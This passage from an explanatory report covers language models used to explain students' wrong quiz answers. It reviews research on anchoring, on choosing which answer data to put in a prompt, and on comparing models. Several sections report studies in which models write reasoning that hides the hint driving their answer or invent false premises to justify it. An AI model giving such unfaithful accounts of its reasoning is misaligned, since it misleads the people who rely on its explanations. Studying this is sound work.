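- When the researchers inserted the wrong option as the model's own earlier answer and asked for an explanation, the increase was 33 points.
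- When the prompt contained an argument for the wrong option, the increase was 67 points.

The argument had the largest effect of the three, even though the user's message said it might not be correct. Supplied reasoning seems to influence the model more than an answer alone. This is another reason to be cautious about transcripts, although a lecture is not an argument for a wrong answer.

In one example, without a hint, GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants. Given a hint towards another option, it argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients overall. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might accept it. On a set of exam questions covering many subjects, 27.2 percent of all the model's responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported its final answer.

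GPT-3.5 is out of date, but newer models still follow hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly released reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before they reply. The models answered 498 questions from academic exams, with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. One hint attributed the option to a Stanford professor, and another presented it as the entry in an answer key. Depending on the model, answers switched to the hinted option in 20 to 45 percent of the hinted runs.

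Another model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those switches. That is higher than earlier work would suggest, but the figure depends heavily on method. Young's automated alternative gave 82.6 percent for the same cases. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8 percent where a 2025 study had found 39 percent, and attributes part of the gap to more explicit hints. Barez and colleagues cite a warning from other researchers that tests of this kind can overstate how misleading written reasoning is.

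Another result matters more to anyone who uses only the model's final answer, which usually doesn't mention the hint. In a rough keyword count, the hint came up in the thinking in about 87.5 percent of cases, but in the final answer in only about 28.6 percent. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A teacher who saves the list of misconceptions and discards the thinking may lose the only visible sign of the anchor.

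Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards rarely reveals the influence of a supplied wrong answer. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), models chose a wrong option 64 to 68 percentage points more often when a sentence attributed it to an expert. When the models were then asked in a separate request to explain their answers, three of the four credited the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent.

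A model can fluently admit to flawed reasoning and still have poor judgement. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes six frontier models that had to match written answers to the ages of the people who wrote them. After each session, the researchers revealed the correct answers and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek V4 most readily described its own reasoning as stereotyping, yet when it judged the texts independently and blind, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. If an analyst asks a model whether the top wrong answer influenced its list, the reply will probably be plausible but deserves little weight.

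The models in these experiments had to find the correct answer, and the hint misled them. When a model is asked to analyze quiz errors, the prompt gives the correct answer and says that the other one is wrong. The switching rates therefore do not estimate how often a model will miss a misconception. The experiments are still relevant because they show that models can write coherent support for an answer they would not have reached alone, often with no sign of this in the text.

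### Signs of commitment before the reasoning starts

If a model's reasoning justifies a conclusion it has already reached, some trace of that conclusion should be present in the model before it writes the first word. Researchers look for such traces with a probe, a small program trained to predict something about a model's behaviour from its activations, the numbers its layers produce.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model was about to switch to a hinted option, using only cases in which the written reasoning did not mention the hint. Before the model had written anything, the probes ranked a random case of switching above a random other case 65 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the most effective hint, the conversation already contained the hinted answer as the model's own, and the user asked for the reasoning behind it. Of the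 hints they tested, this one is closest in form to a request to explain a student's answer.

In Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, a probe of the activations could identify the hinted option almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell to little better than chance halfway through, then returned to 95 percent near the end. The middle of such an explanation may read like open-minded analysis, and the probe finds little trace of the hint there, but the conclusion can still return to the hinted option.

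Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, went further and changed the answer the model was committed to. They found the direction in the activations that separated cases where the model would answer "yes" from those where it would answer "no", and shifted the activations along it while the model wrote. This often reversed the final answer. When the new answer was wrong, the model sometimes made up a false premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and argued correctly from it. Other times it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow.

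Both failures have counterparts in misconception analysis. A conclusion that does not follow from its premises is a failure of forward consistency, and a careful reader can catch it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) documents a cruder version, in which a model solves the problem correctly and then forces the result to the wrong answer. An invented premise is harder to deal with. A false statement is normally a sign of bad reasoning, but a teacher who asks for an account of a misconception wants a false statement that leads to the wrong answer. The teacher therefore can't tell from the statement's falsity whether students believe it or the model made it up.

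Early commitment is common but not universal. Cox and colleagues could predict the final answer very accurately on most of their tasks, but less well on logic puzzles, where writing out the steps improved accuracy most. They mostly used fairly small models without special training in reasoning. When they tried a reasoning model, pushing its activations rarely changed the answer. But in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found early decisions in reasoning models choosing whether to call an outside tool. Pushing the activations reversed the choice in 7 to 79 percent of cases, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice.

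*Why2Speak* (2026) is a counterexample to the finding that activations often contain the answer in advance. It studied a system that can decline to act. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision no better than the text alone allowed, and its predictions became nearly perfect only at the very end. The paper also warns that a probe applied after the reasoning may just pick up what the model has already written. By July 2026, *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) nevertheless treated the basic finding as established.

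The prompt for a quiz analysis includes the answer, so no probe is needed to show that the answer came before the reasoning. The model may also settle early on one explanation of that answer and then write as though it had weighed several, but none of these experiments tested that.

### When using the answer counts as bias

A teacher could fairly object that the whole task is to explain 33, so the model has to start from it. A doctor explaining a fever starts from the fever, and that isn't anchoring. Research on written reasoning is also mostly about whether the text describes how the model reached its answer, whereas a teacher wants to know how the students reached theirs. A model could find the right misconception by working backwards from 33.

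The objection is right that dependence on the answer does not prove bias by itself. For example, high trajectory anchoring would not be a fault in a list of misconceptions. But the doctor also considers several causes of the fever and looks for evidence that distinguishes them. Using the answer becomes a bias when the model explains it just as confidently whether or not a belief caused it, or when the model leaves out explanations it would otherwise give.

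Confidence should vary because wrong answers have different causes. The education company Eedi writes questions in which each wrong option is meant to reveal a particular misconception, but its *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* notes that students also choose those options through slips, disengagement and guessing. The mix can differ widely between questions, as the candle and mercury questions show. Suppose that everyone who chose a less popular wrong option was guessing, and that guesses were spread evenly across all the wrong options. Guesses would then account for 8 of the top wrong answer's 59 percentage points in the candle question, or about one in seven, and 12 of its 26 in the mercury question, or nearly half. A model that is equally sure of a misconception in both cases is overconfident in at least one of them.

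In the medical course study, part of any such overconfidence would be the fault of the prompt, which left out the counts.

Comparing a model's explanations with those it gives in the blind condition shows which ones it dropped, but some omissions may be legitimate updating. Suppose a model given only 50 − 23 lists three misconceptions: never borrowing, believing that 0 − 3 is 3, and forgetting to reduce the tens digit. When the prompt adds that most students who were wrong answered 33, the model lists only the failure to borrow. Omitting the belief about zero is a bias however the prompt is worded, because that belief also produces 33. Omitting the forgotten tens digit, which produces 37, is correct if the prompt asked why students answered 33. It is a bias if the prompt asked what misconceptions the class holds, because the popularity of 33 does not show that nobody answered 37.

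## Choosing which student answers to show the model

How much a model leaves out depends partly on what the analyst puts in the prompt. The analyst can include no student answers, only the most common wrong answer, every distractor with the number of students who chose it, or students' own written answers. Parker and Zavala-Cerna included only the most common wrong answer from first attempts. Researchers do not seem to have compared all four choices on the same questions, so the arguments for each come from arithmetic and related research, especially research on how well models predict which distractors students choose.

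### An invented class with 160 wrong answers

The numbers in this example are invented. A large class answers a question with four options. The correct option is B, and 160 students choose another one. The table shows their reasons, which a real analyst would not know. The labels m1 to m4 stand for different misconceptions.

| Option | m1 | m2 | m3 | m4 | Slip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
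| A | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 88 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 60 | 50 | 18 | 16 | 16 | 160 |

The slips on A are careless errors, and those on D are guesses. The other 144 students hold a misconception. The most common is m1, with 60 students, followed by m2, with 50. m2 is easy to miss because the students who hold it split between A and C. Among students who chose A, m1 is three times as common as m2, but in the whole class the ratio is only six to five.

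A model that identifies only m1 accounts for 60 of the 144 students, or 42 percent. A lesson based on its answer would do little to help the 50 students with m2, even though 20 of them chose the same option as the students with m1.

One misconception can lead to two wrong options on a real test. Suppose a question asks how long two balls, one twice as heavy as the other, take to fall from a roof. A student who believes that heavy things fall faster could choose "the heavy ball takes half as long" or "the heavy ball takes less time, but more than half as long". Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, compared students' answers to a physics test with a published list of misconceptions. Some misconceptions on that list correspond to two or three wrong options for the same question.

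*Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* (Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) found the same loose link between error descriptions and wrong answers in school mathematics. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2, an openly released model, a description of an error and told it to solve a problem as a student making that error would. Its answer was consistent with the described error 92 percent of the time, but matched a distractor that the question writers had linked to the error only 62 percent of the time. The researchers point out that a description of an error usually allows more than one wrong answer.

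### No student answers

A blind prompt can't anchor the model on the most common wrong answer. The model has to rely on whatever it learned about students' errors during training.

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared the probability a model gave each wrong answer with the share of students who chose it. They used 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students. For five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The models' probabilities therefore gave some indication of which wrong answers attract students, but not a reliable one. The average correlation is also a poor guide to how well a model will do on any particular question, because each question has only three wrong answers.

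The correlations fell to between 0.13 and 0.18 when Liu and colleagues scored the text of each answer separately instead of having the model choose among lettered options. They suggest that students also compare the options with one another. This is some reason to keep the full list of options in a blind prompt.

The match was closer on questions that the models themselves got wrong. On these, they chose the students' most common wrong answer 51 to 59 percent of the time, apart from one small model at 49 percent. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would give 33 percent. But the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, got only 435 questions wrong, so this comparison does not cover the 2,767 it got right.

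Newer models make even fewer mistakes. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compares real students with models simulating them. The students answered 69 percent of questions correctly on average, while the more capable models, including GPT-5.4, approached 98 percent. An analyst can't learn much about students' errors from models that make so few.

The alternative is to ask the model to predict which wrong answers students choose. Worden and colleagues did this with four openly released models and 236 mathematics questions from their dataset, FoundationalASSIST. They gave each model the correct answer and asked which distractor students chose most often and, separately, which one students chose least often.

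In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used openly released models to simulate classes of students at four skill levels answering 631 mathematics questions from a US national test. They then checked whether the most common wrong answer in the simulated class was also the most common among real students.

| Study | What the model had to match | Success | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
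| Liu and colleagues | Top wrong answer, when the model itself was wrong | 49–59% | 33% |
| Worden and colleagues | Most chosen distractor | 35.5–47.9% | 35.8% |
| Worden and colleagues | Least chosen distractor | 20.5–39.7% | 35.8% |
| Acquaye and colleagues | Top wrong answer, from a simulated class | 31–47% | 25–33% |

When a question has four options, a random guess among the three wrong ones would be right a third of the time, not 25 percent of the time as Acquaye and colleagues state. Their weakest models therefore did about as well as guessing. The simulated classes were much better at predicting how hard a question was. For the best combination of models, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the grade. A model can evidently predict that many students will fail a question without being able to predict which wrong answer they will choose.

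The FoundationalASSIST results probably understate the models' ability somewhat. Worden and colleagues included questions with as few as ten responses and only one wrong answer, so the "most chosen" distractor may sometimes be one student's choice, which even a perfect judge of students would sometimes fail to predict.

The low scores for the least chosen distractor matter more for minority misconceptions. Three of the four models did worse than random guessing, so they often named a distractor that a fair number of students had chosen. Worden and colleagues suggest that the models have learned common misconceptions from educational texts but not why other errors are rare. A simpler possibility is that the models sometimes ignored the word "least" and named the most tempting distractor.

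In another test, Worden and colleagues gave the models about 50 to 400 of a student's previous answers and asked them to predict the student's exact answer to the next question. When that answer was wrong, the models predicted it only 4 to 14 percent of the time, and longer histories mostly didn't help. An analyst therefore needs students' actual answers to a question to find out which wrong answers they gave.

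A blind list can also include misconceptions that nobody in the class holds. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that produced more varied errors often produced less realistic ones. Code from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was less similar to real students' code than GPT-4o's was. A longer blind list may therefore include more of the minority misconceptions, but also more that no student holds.

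The model's own errors are also an unreliable guide to student misconceptions. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer in 97 percent of runs on a physics question that 87 percent of students answered correctly. The researchers traced the failure to the word "comoving", which had entered the question through translation.

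### Keeping the correct answer in the prompt

A prompt that leaves out students' answers can still include the correct answer. Zengaffinen and colleagues asked models to write three distractors for each of 429 school mathematics questions, then counted how many of each question's three expert-written distractors the models reproduced. DeepSeek-V3.2 reproduced 52 percent of them without the correct answer in the prompt and 56 percent with it. The paper's abstract describes this gain of four percentage points as an 8 percent improvement, which is relative to the starting score.

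The effect is modest, and each score has a margin of error of three points, but the researchers consider the difference statistically significant. They also tried a prompt that set out a detailed procedure. That prompt scored 55 percent, an improvement they did not consider significant.

The correct answer plausibly helps by making the model's own solution more likely to be right. In over 90 percent of the written reasoning that the researchers examined, the model first solved the problem step by step. It then usually changed one of the steps to produce an error. If the solution is wrong, the resulting errors are less likely to resemble students' errors. Zengaffinen and colleagues say the correct solution "anchors" the model. Anchoring is useful here because a misconception is easier to describe as a departure from the right method. The benefit is probably smaller for a model that would have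 solved the problem anyway.

In 15 problems from the same study that the researchers read closely, DeepSeek-V3.2 considered an average of 12.6 ways a student might go wrong before choosing three distractors. In 30 problems with low scores, models discarded about one wrong answer per problem that fitted a plausible student error. A blind prompt that asks for every plausible misconception, rather than the best three, may recover some of these answers.

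### The top wrong answer alone

The best argument for including the most common wrong answer is that models often misidentify it. In the FoundationalASSIST test and the simulated classes, they were wrong more than half the time. Real answer data corrects those mistakes and stops the model from basing its whole analysis on an option that few students chose.

When the model would have guessed the most common wrong answer anyway, a prompt that presents it as the one to explain reinforces an existing tendency. The errors that Liu and colleagues recorded already favoured the most popular distractor. The prompt also gives no information about the less popular distractors, which models are worst at judging. These studies measured which options models chose, not the explanations they gave, so it is an inference that a model's list of misconceptions would narrow in the same way.

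The model may lean partly towards answers that are familiar. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested models on versions of a question that differed only in how popular the distractors were. "Popular" there means well known, not chosen by many students. By analogy, a model may favour misconceptions that textbooks discuss over ones peculiar to a class or course.

In the invented class, the prompt would say that students chose A. A careful model could name both m1 and m2, since both lead to A, and cover 110 of the 144 students, or 76 percent. This is much better than naming m1 alone, but the model has to look for other explanations after finding one that works. Answer A gives no sign of m3 or m4, so the model could include them only by guessing.

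The top wrong answer may still be enough for some purposes. A teacher with ten minutes to spend on one error needs a good explanation of that error more than a complete list. The risk is also lower when a single distractor dominates, as in the candle question, where 71 percent of wrong answers went to one option. But the analyst has to look at all the counts to know this, and adding them to the prompt then takes almost no extra work.

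### Every distractor with its count

Including the full counts for the invented class in the prompt (88 students chose A, 48 chose C and 24 chose D) would give the model a reason to explain C and D, which together account for 45 percent of the wrong answers. The model could also look for a misconception that leads to more than one wrong answer.

That second step matters because a model that names one misconception for each distractor might list m1, m3 and m4. These cover 94 students, fewer than the 110 covered by m1 and m2, even though the list is longer and addresses every distractor. A prompt with counts should therefore ask for several possible explanations of each distractor, and for any misconception that could explain two or more distractors.

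As in the subtraction example, the counts show how many students chose each option, not how many have each misconception. A model that explained A by m1 and C by m2 could report that m1 was nearly twice as common as m2, when 60 students have m1 and 50 have m2. The prompt can prevent some of this confusion by stating that students may have chosen the same option for different reasons.

Diener and colleagues offer a way to summarise the counts. Let pᵢ be the share of wrong answers that went to distractor i. The effective number of distractors is then

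D′ = 2^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

D′ is 1 if everyone who was wrong chose the same distractor, and 3 if they spread evenly over three distractors. Dividing D′ by the number of available distractors gives a score that reaches 1 when the spread is even, so we can compare questions with different numbers of distractors.

The researchers used this score on a 47-question mechanics test taken by two groups of physics students in Botswana, 48 in one academic year and 206 in the next. Questions with concentrated wrong answers in one group tended to have them in the other too, with a rank correlation of 0.78. On 36 questions with a documented misconception, an average of 68 percent of wrong answers in the first group and 65 percent in the second matched it. A cluster of wrong answers on one distractor is therefore useful evidence of a shared misconception. But about a third of the wrong answers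 on those questions didn't match the documented misconception, and some may have come from less common ones.

An even spread is harder to interpret. In the invented class, the three shares are 55, 30 and 15 percent, so D′ is about 2.65 and the score is 0.88, close to the highest scores in the Botswana data (about 0.9). That score suggests students guessed almost at random, yet 90 percent of the wrong answers came from misconceptions. Diener and colleagues also warn that an even spread is consistent with guessing but does not prove it, because each distractor may attract students with a different partial understanding. An analyst can use the score to decide which questions to examine first, but should not discard the others as noise.

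Counts from small classes can miss a wrong answer entirely. If 15 percent of wrong answers to a question go to D in the long run, as in the example, there is about a 7 percent chance that nobody chooses D in a class that produces only 16 wrong answers. Combining classes from several years makes such gaps less likely, provided the question and the teaching have not changed much.

An older experiment with numbers offers some support for showing a model more than one answer. In 2024, Lou and Sun gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions with another person's prediction as a hint. One question asked for the afternoon temperature in Ottawa, with a hint of either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4o's average answers under the two hints differed by 15.3 degrees. Adding an instruction to ignore the hint did not help, as the averages then differed by 15.6 degrees.

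Putting both predictions in one prompt worked better. GPT-4 answered 68.5 degrees on average, compared with 68 when it saw neither. The method brought GPT-4 close to the answer it gave with no predictions on 8 of 12 questions. In all 8, one prediction was above that answer and the other was below it. The method failed on the other four questions. On one of these, GPT-4 answered 6 with no predictions, 9 with one, 11.7 with the other, and 10 with both.

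In both examples, the answer with two predictions is roughly halfway between them or between the answers they produced separately. The model may have averaged the two, which works only when the unanchored answer is near the middle. It cannot average misconceptions, because no belief lies halfway between m1 and m4. The better reason to show every distractor is that it gives the model more errors to explain. The counts may still anchor it, and a model shown 88 beside 24 could devote most of its reply to A. Asking about each distractor in turn should limit this, although none of these experiments tested it.

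### Students' own written answers

Neither the answer counts nor the top wrong answer can distinguish the 60 students who chose A because of m1 from the 20 who chose it because of m2. Written answers sometimes can, even when they are just a typed number. On the spice-mix question, one student wrote 27, and Worden and colleagues interpret the answer 1/12 as a sign of a different misconception, that of inverting the relationship. A multiple-choice version would show this difference only if its author had included both numbers as options.

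Students' explanations reveal more than their final answers. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025), a model analysed explanations from 1,153 students, and human graders scored 231 for comparison. The model's average for fully correct answers (a right answer with a right explanation) was within 3 percentage points of the graders'. This suggests that the model was not systematically lenient or harsh, though it doesn't prove that the model and the graders agreed about each student.

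The study also found students who chose the right answer for a wrong reason. In the invented class, some of those who chose B might also hold m2 and have got this question right by luck. Any analysis based only on distractors would miss these students, however good the prompt, because they never appear in counts of wrong answers.

Written answers don't stop a model from finding misconceptions where there are none. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) examines how models diagnosed students' difficulties from transcripts of school mathematics tutoring. Whenever human coders had diagnosed something other than a conceptual gap, the models' most common mistake was to diagnose one. In one transcript, an unclear passage hid the student's final answer. The human coders declined to diagnose the difficulty, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

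This tendency would matter most for option D in the invented class, where 8 of the 24 students guessed. A student who writes "I just picked one" has given good evidence of a slip, but the model needs an explicit option to say so. The prompt should therefore also let the model answer, for each student, that there is no misconception or that there is too little evidence to tell.

The other drawbacks are practical. Most existing quizzes don't collect explanations, and students may write very little or make up a reason after answering. Explanations can also contain names or personal details, which an analyst should remove before sending the explanations to an outside company.

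A small sample can be very informative. If the analyst in the example collected explanations from ten randomly chosen students who had answered A, there would be about a 94 percent chance of including at least one with m2. One clear explanation would show that A has a second cause, though not how common it is. Sampling C and D as well would give m3 and m4 a chance to appear. Ten explanations drawn only from A would repeat the original problem, because the model would still see only students who chose A.

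An analyst can use more than one of these sources, but should run the blind prompt first or in a separate conversation, because telling a model to forget counts or explanations it has already seen does not make its next list blind.

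## Choosing the model and how long it reasons

A model can be good at explaining wrong answers and still be easy to anchor. Two experiments from October 2026 included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In one, it correctly described the misconception behind a wrong answer to a programming question 87 percent of the time. In the other, with extended reasoning off, it was the most strongly anchored of seven models. An analyst choosing a model therefore has to consider its ability to explain wrong answers separately from its susceptibility to anchoring.

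### Ability to diagnose an error

The first experiment is the closest available test of the task. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, took 30 misconceptions about Python from a public catalogue. For each one, Claude Fable 5 wrote a four-option multiple-choice question and a true/false question, making 60 questions in all. Each question had at least one wrong answer that a student with that misconception would choose.

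One program checks whether a list contains anything and, if it does, whether the first item is 1. The list is empty, so Python stops after the first check and the program prints "safe". A student who believes Python always runs both checks would expect an error, because an empty list has no first item.

Yeltekin gave 13 models each question with its wrong answer and asked them to identify the misconception, first in their own words and then by choosing from all 30. Claude Fable 5 graded the free-text answers, with human review. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses for seven of the models.

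| Model | Free text, all | Free text, multiple choice | Free text, true/false | List of 30, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.7 | 86.7 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.3 | 80.0 | 96.7 | 95.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 96.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 76.7 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 68.3 | 50.0 | 86.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 53.3 |

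The six commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 85 to 92 percent in free text and 92 to 98 percent with the list. The best and worst of them were four questions apart in free text, which is too little to rank them. All four models from the older Qwen2.5 family did slightly worse with the list. A model choosing from the list also can't report a misconception that is missing from it.

True/false questions were easier because each one was more directly about a single misconception, which gave the model a strong clue. The multiple-choice scores, 77 to 87 percent for the commercial models, are a better guide to how a model would do on an ordinary quiz. Even these may be too high, because each question was written around a known misconception, and many quiz distractors have no clear origin of that kind.

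The study can't show whether a model overlooks other misconceptions, because each question had one intended misconception and naming it was enough for full marks. Under the same scoring, a model that explained the answer 33 in the subtraction question as a failure to borrow would get 100 percent without mentioning the belief about zero. Like an anchored prompt, the study's prompt gave the model a question and one wrong answer to explain. High scores show that models can find the expected explanation, but a model that never looked for another could also achieve them.

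Specialised coding models had no consistent advantage, even though the questions were about code. Qwen3-Coder 30B gave fewer correct diagnoses than the general Qwen3 30B. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the coding model with 7 billion parameters did better than its general counterpart, and the two models with 14 billion did about equally well. When Yeltekin asked the models to answer as a student with a given misconception would, Qwen3-Coder 30B chose that student's answer only 45 percent of the time, against 87 percent for the general Qwen3 30B. The coding model's written reasoning began with the misconception, then turned to solving the problem correctly. The commercial models also did this on 3 to 15 percent of questions.

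Small models are weaker on mathematics too. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) reports tests on 220 mathematics errors, each with 55 candidate misconceptions. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose the right one 54.5 percent of the time. Mistral-7B was the best at detecting that a student had made a mistake, but it identified at most 25.5 percent of the misconceptions. Scores were highest for procedural errors and lowest for conceptual ones, which is a bad sign for using small models on a subject like immunology.

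A model that detects more misconceptions may also wrongly flag more students who have none. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) compares how well models detect misconceptions in students who answered correctly. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, found 51 of 61, while Gemini 3 Flash found 43. But Gemma also wrongly flagged about 400 (18 percent) of the 2,221 students who had no misconception, while Gemini wrongly flagged about 200. BERT, a much older kind of model that the researchers trained on labelled examples, found only 35 of the 61 but wrongly flagged about 16 students. An analyst who cares most about minority misconceptions might accept Gemma's false alarms if someone has time to check them.

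Training on labelled examples can also make a smaller model competitive with larger ones. Eedi reports that a model it trained on tutors' diagnoses outperformed much larger commercial models at identifying misconceptions from tutoring conversations. Few teachers have such data, but a quiz company might.

### Confidence and knowledge

Research on susceptibility to anchoring mostly uses numbers as anchors. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 50 factual questions. One question was how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. Before the question, they mentioned in the prompt that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or, in another version, 79. They measured how much probability the model gave to each of nine possible answers, and how much of that probability shifted when they added the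 slot machine.

Models shifted less toward the anchor when they had been confident beforehand, meaning they had given one answer a high probability. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with a shift about 4 percentage points smaller. After adjusting for confidence, the accuracy of the model's original estimate made no detectable difference to the shift.

Part of this link may come from how probabilities work. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and an anchor reduces the log-odds of its preferred answer by 1. A starting probability of 50 percent falls to 27 percent, but one of 95 percent falls only to about 87 percent. The confident model's answer changes less, even though the anchor's push is equally strong. For an analyst, the practical result is the same whether or not this explains the link.

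Knowledge made a much starker difference in Bose (2026), *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, which tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Bose used the anchoring index, a standard measure from psychology:

anchoring index = (median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

If the anchors are 100 and 200 and the median answers are 130 and 170, the index is 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. People typically score about 0.5.

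On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B had a median index of 0.000. On questions about invented commodities, which it could know nothing about, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01. Telling the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring did not reduce the effect.

Bose points out that this may not be a bias. When someone asks about a made-up commodity and mentions one number, using that number is reasonable because it is the only evidence available. Bose also tested anchoring on only one model and did not include questions on which the model had partial knowledge.

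In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), Huang, Bie and colleagues came closer to that middle ground by choosing questions whose answers were real but unfamiliar to common models, such as the number of fjords in Norway. When models first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor, each model's average index was between 0.28 and 0.62. This suggests that partial knowledge leads to partial anchoring, although the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

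### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models tend to resist numerical anchors better. Huang and colleagues measured the share of their questions that showed a clear anchoring effect. It was 60.5 percent for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 34.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 27.3 percent for GPT-4o. Two large reasoning models had the lowest shares, with 25 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 22 percent for Qwen3-235B.

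*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 45 models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of anchored answers fell from 42 percent at 7 billion parameters to 30 percent at 14 billion and 24 percent at 72 billion. Across the eight biases studied, the benefit of size tapered off above about 32 billion parameters.

Large models can still be anchored in some tasks. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models that graded other models' work, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, changed their scores when the prompt included an earlier score. A single model's susceptibility can also vary between questions. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six small, older models on several questions about United Nations membership. For Llama 2 7B, the effect varied widely in size and sometimes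 reversed. One or two trial questions are therefore not enough to judge a model.

The evidence on reasoning is more divided. The reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested were also much larger than most of the others, so size could also explain their low scores. Knipper and colleagues' results allow fairer comparisons. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave anchored answers 27 percent of the time, against 28 percent for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of that size. For 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the figures were 38 percent with reasoning training and 35 percent without. The only bias that reasoning training clearly reduced was framing, where the wording of a choice changes the answer.

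Price negotiations give the best evidence in favour of reasoning. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had one model sell goods to another and told some sellers to open with a high price. They scored each deal on a scale where 1 means the buyer paid its target price and 0 means it paid the most it should accept. The table shows how much the high opening price lowered the buyer's score.

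| Buyer | Not warned | Warned about the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 did, with or without a warning. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o only with a warning. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,850, and both models, acting as buyers, knew about the tactic. GPT-4o settled at $2,400, while o1 kept bargaining until the price reached $1,950.

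The GPT-4o version in these negotiations was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which Parker and Zavala-Cerna also used for the medical courses. A high opening price clearly swayed it, but that doesn't show how it handles a common wrong answer. Unlike a buyer, a model explaining a quiz error has no opponent to resist or target to aim for, so longer reasoning may just produce a more detailed case for the first explanation.

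The other October 2026 experiment, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), tested reasoning length directly. It gave seven models 30 business scenarios covering six biases, with and without the biasing detail. Reasoning models could use up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens before answering. In the five anchoring scenarios, the anchor moved answers by an average of 16 percent of the scale, or between one and two steps on an 11-point scale. The effect did not reliably shrink when the models reasoned for longer.

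The token limits poorly predicted how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 tokens at the lowest limit and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit, while DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded the lowest one. An analyst who raises the limit may get little or no extra reasoning, and should check the token count that the service reports.

Kraishan tested only five anchoring scenarios and could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result is also weak evidence about much longer reasoning, because the models averaged at most about 3,400 tokens in any combination of setting and scenario. But the comparisons for Claude and GPT-5.1 are relatively well controlled, because the reasoning and non-reasoning versions were the same underlying model. Together with Knipper and colleagues' figures, these comparisons are a good reason not to treat longer reasoning as protection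 from an anchor.

Simple additions to the prompt had mixed effects. When Kraishan told models to restate every number before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth on average, which was not quite statistically significant. Huang and colleagues told two small models to think carefully, and both became slightly more anchored. Giving the models relevant background facts did not change anchoring in Qwen2.5 7B and raised the share of anchored questions for Llama 3.1 8B from 35 to 51 percent. The results with background facts are another reason to doubt that a lecture transcript would keep a model from anchoring on the most common wrong answer.

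### Where numerical anchoring arises inside a model

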